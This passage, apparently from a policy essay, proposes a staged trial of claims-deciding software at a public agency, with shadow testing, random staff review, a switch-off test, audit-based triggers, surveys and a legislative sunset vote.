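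| Month | What happens | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | The agency publishes what the software will decide, and the legislature authorises a one-year trial | The contract lets the agency leave without a fee and keep its records |
| −9 | Pollsters survey the public and claimants, both in the region and in a similar one without the software | The agency publishes the results before launch |
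| −3 | The software processes real claims, but only the decisions of staff count | It wrongly refuses no more claims than staff do |
| 0 | The software starts deciding claims, and letters tell claimants when it has done so | Staff still decide a random tenth of claims |
| 3 | The agency switches the software off for two weeks | Urgent payments arrive on time |
| 6 | Pollsters repeat the survey and outside auditors report | The agency publishes both |
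| 12 | The authorisation ends and the software goes off | Staff can handle every claim |
| 13 | Pollsters ask whether the agency should bring it back | Respondents first learn what the software did and what went wrong |
| 14 | The legislature votes | Without a vote in favour, the software stays off |

The random tenth of claims keeps some staff in practice and gives auditors a fair comparison, since those claims are no easier or harder than the rest. The month 13 survey takes place while the software is off, so support for bringing it back can't simply be a preference for leaving things as they are.

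The two-week switch-off directly measures how much the agency depends on the software. If staff can decide 2,500 claims a week, 3,000 will be waiting at the end of the test. The software could clear those once it was switched back on, but if it were withdrawn permanently, the backlog would grow by 1,500 a week. The agency would then know, nine months before the authorisation ends, that it needs 60% more capacity. If it had to stop using the software earlier and added that capacity evenly over eight weeks, the backlog would peak at about 6,000 claims, or a week and a half of work, which is unpleasant but manageable if urgent claims go first.

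Some events should lead to action without waiting for the next date:

- If the supplier updates the model or the agency changes a threshold, the new version goes back to processing claims without deciding them until it passes the same test.
- If the agency wants to use the software or its data for another purpose, the legislature votes first.
- If a monthly audit finds that the software's rate of wrongful refusals is two percentage points above the staff's, staff take over all refusals.
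- If a court finds the decisions unlawful, or a fault stops payments to many people, the software goes off within a day.

If the audit checked 1,000 decisions by the software and 1,000 by staff each month, it could estimate the gap between their error rates with a margin of error of about two percentage points when those rates are near 5%. A true gap of two points would set off the trigger in about half of all months, so the chance of missing it three months in a row would be about one in eight. Auditors from outside the agency should be able to act on these triggers themselves, because the officials who chose the software have reasons to delay.

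If the legislature renews the authorisation, the renewal should last no more than two years, with another switch-off test each year. These measures are expensive, and paying for spare staff will use up part of the savings that made the software attractive. A later legislature could also repeal the end date, as San Francisco's did, but it would have to do so in a public vote, with the surveys and audits already published.

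When the agency ends the system, it also has to deal with the decisions the system made. It should keep the records of those decisions long enough for people to appeal, offer anyone the system refused a new decision by staff, and tell every office that received the system's scores to stop using them.
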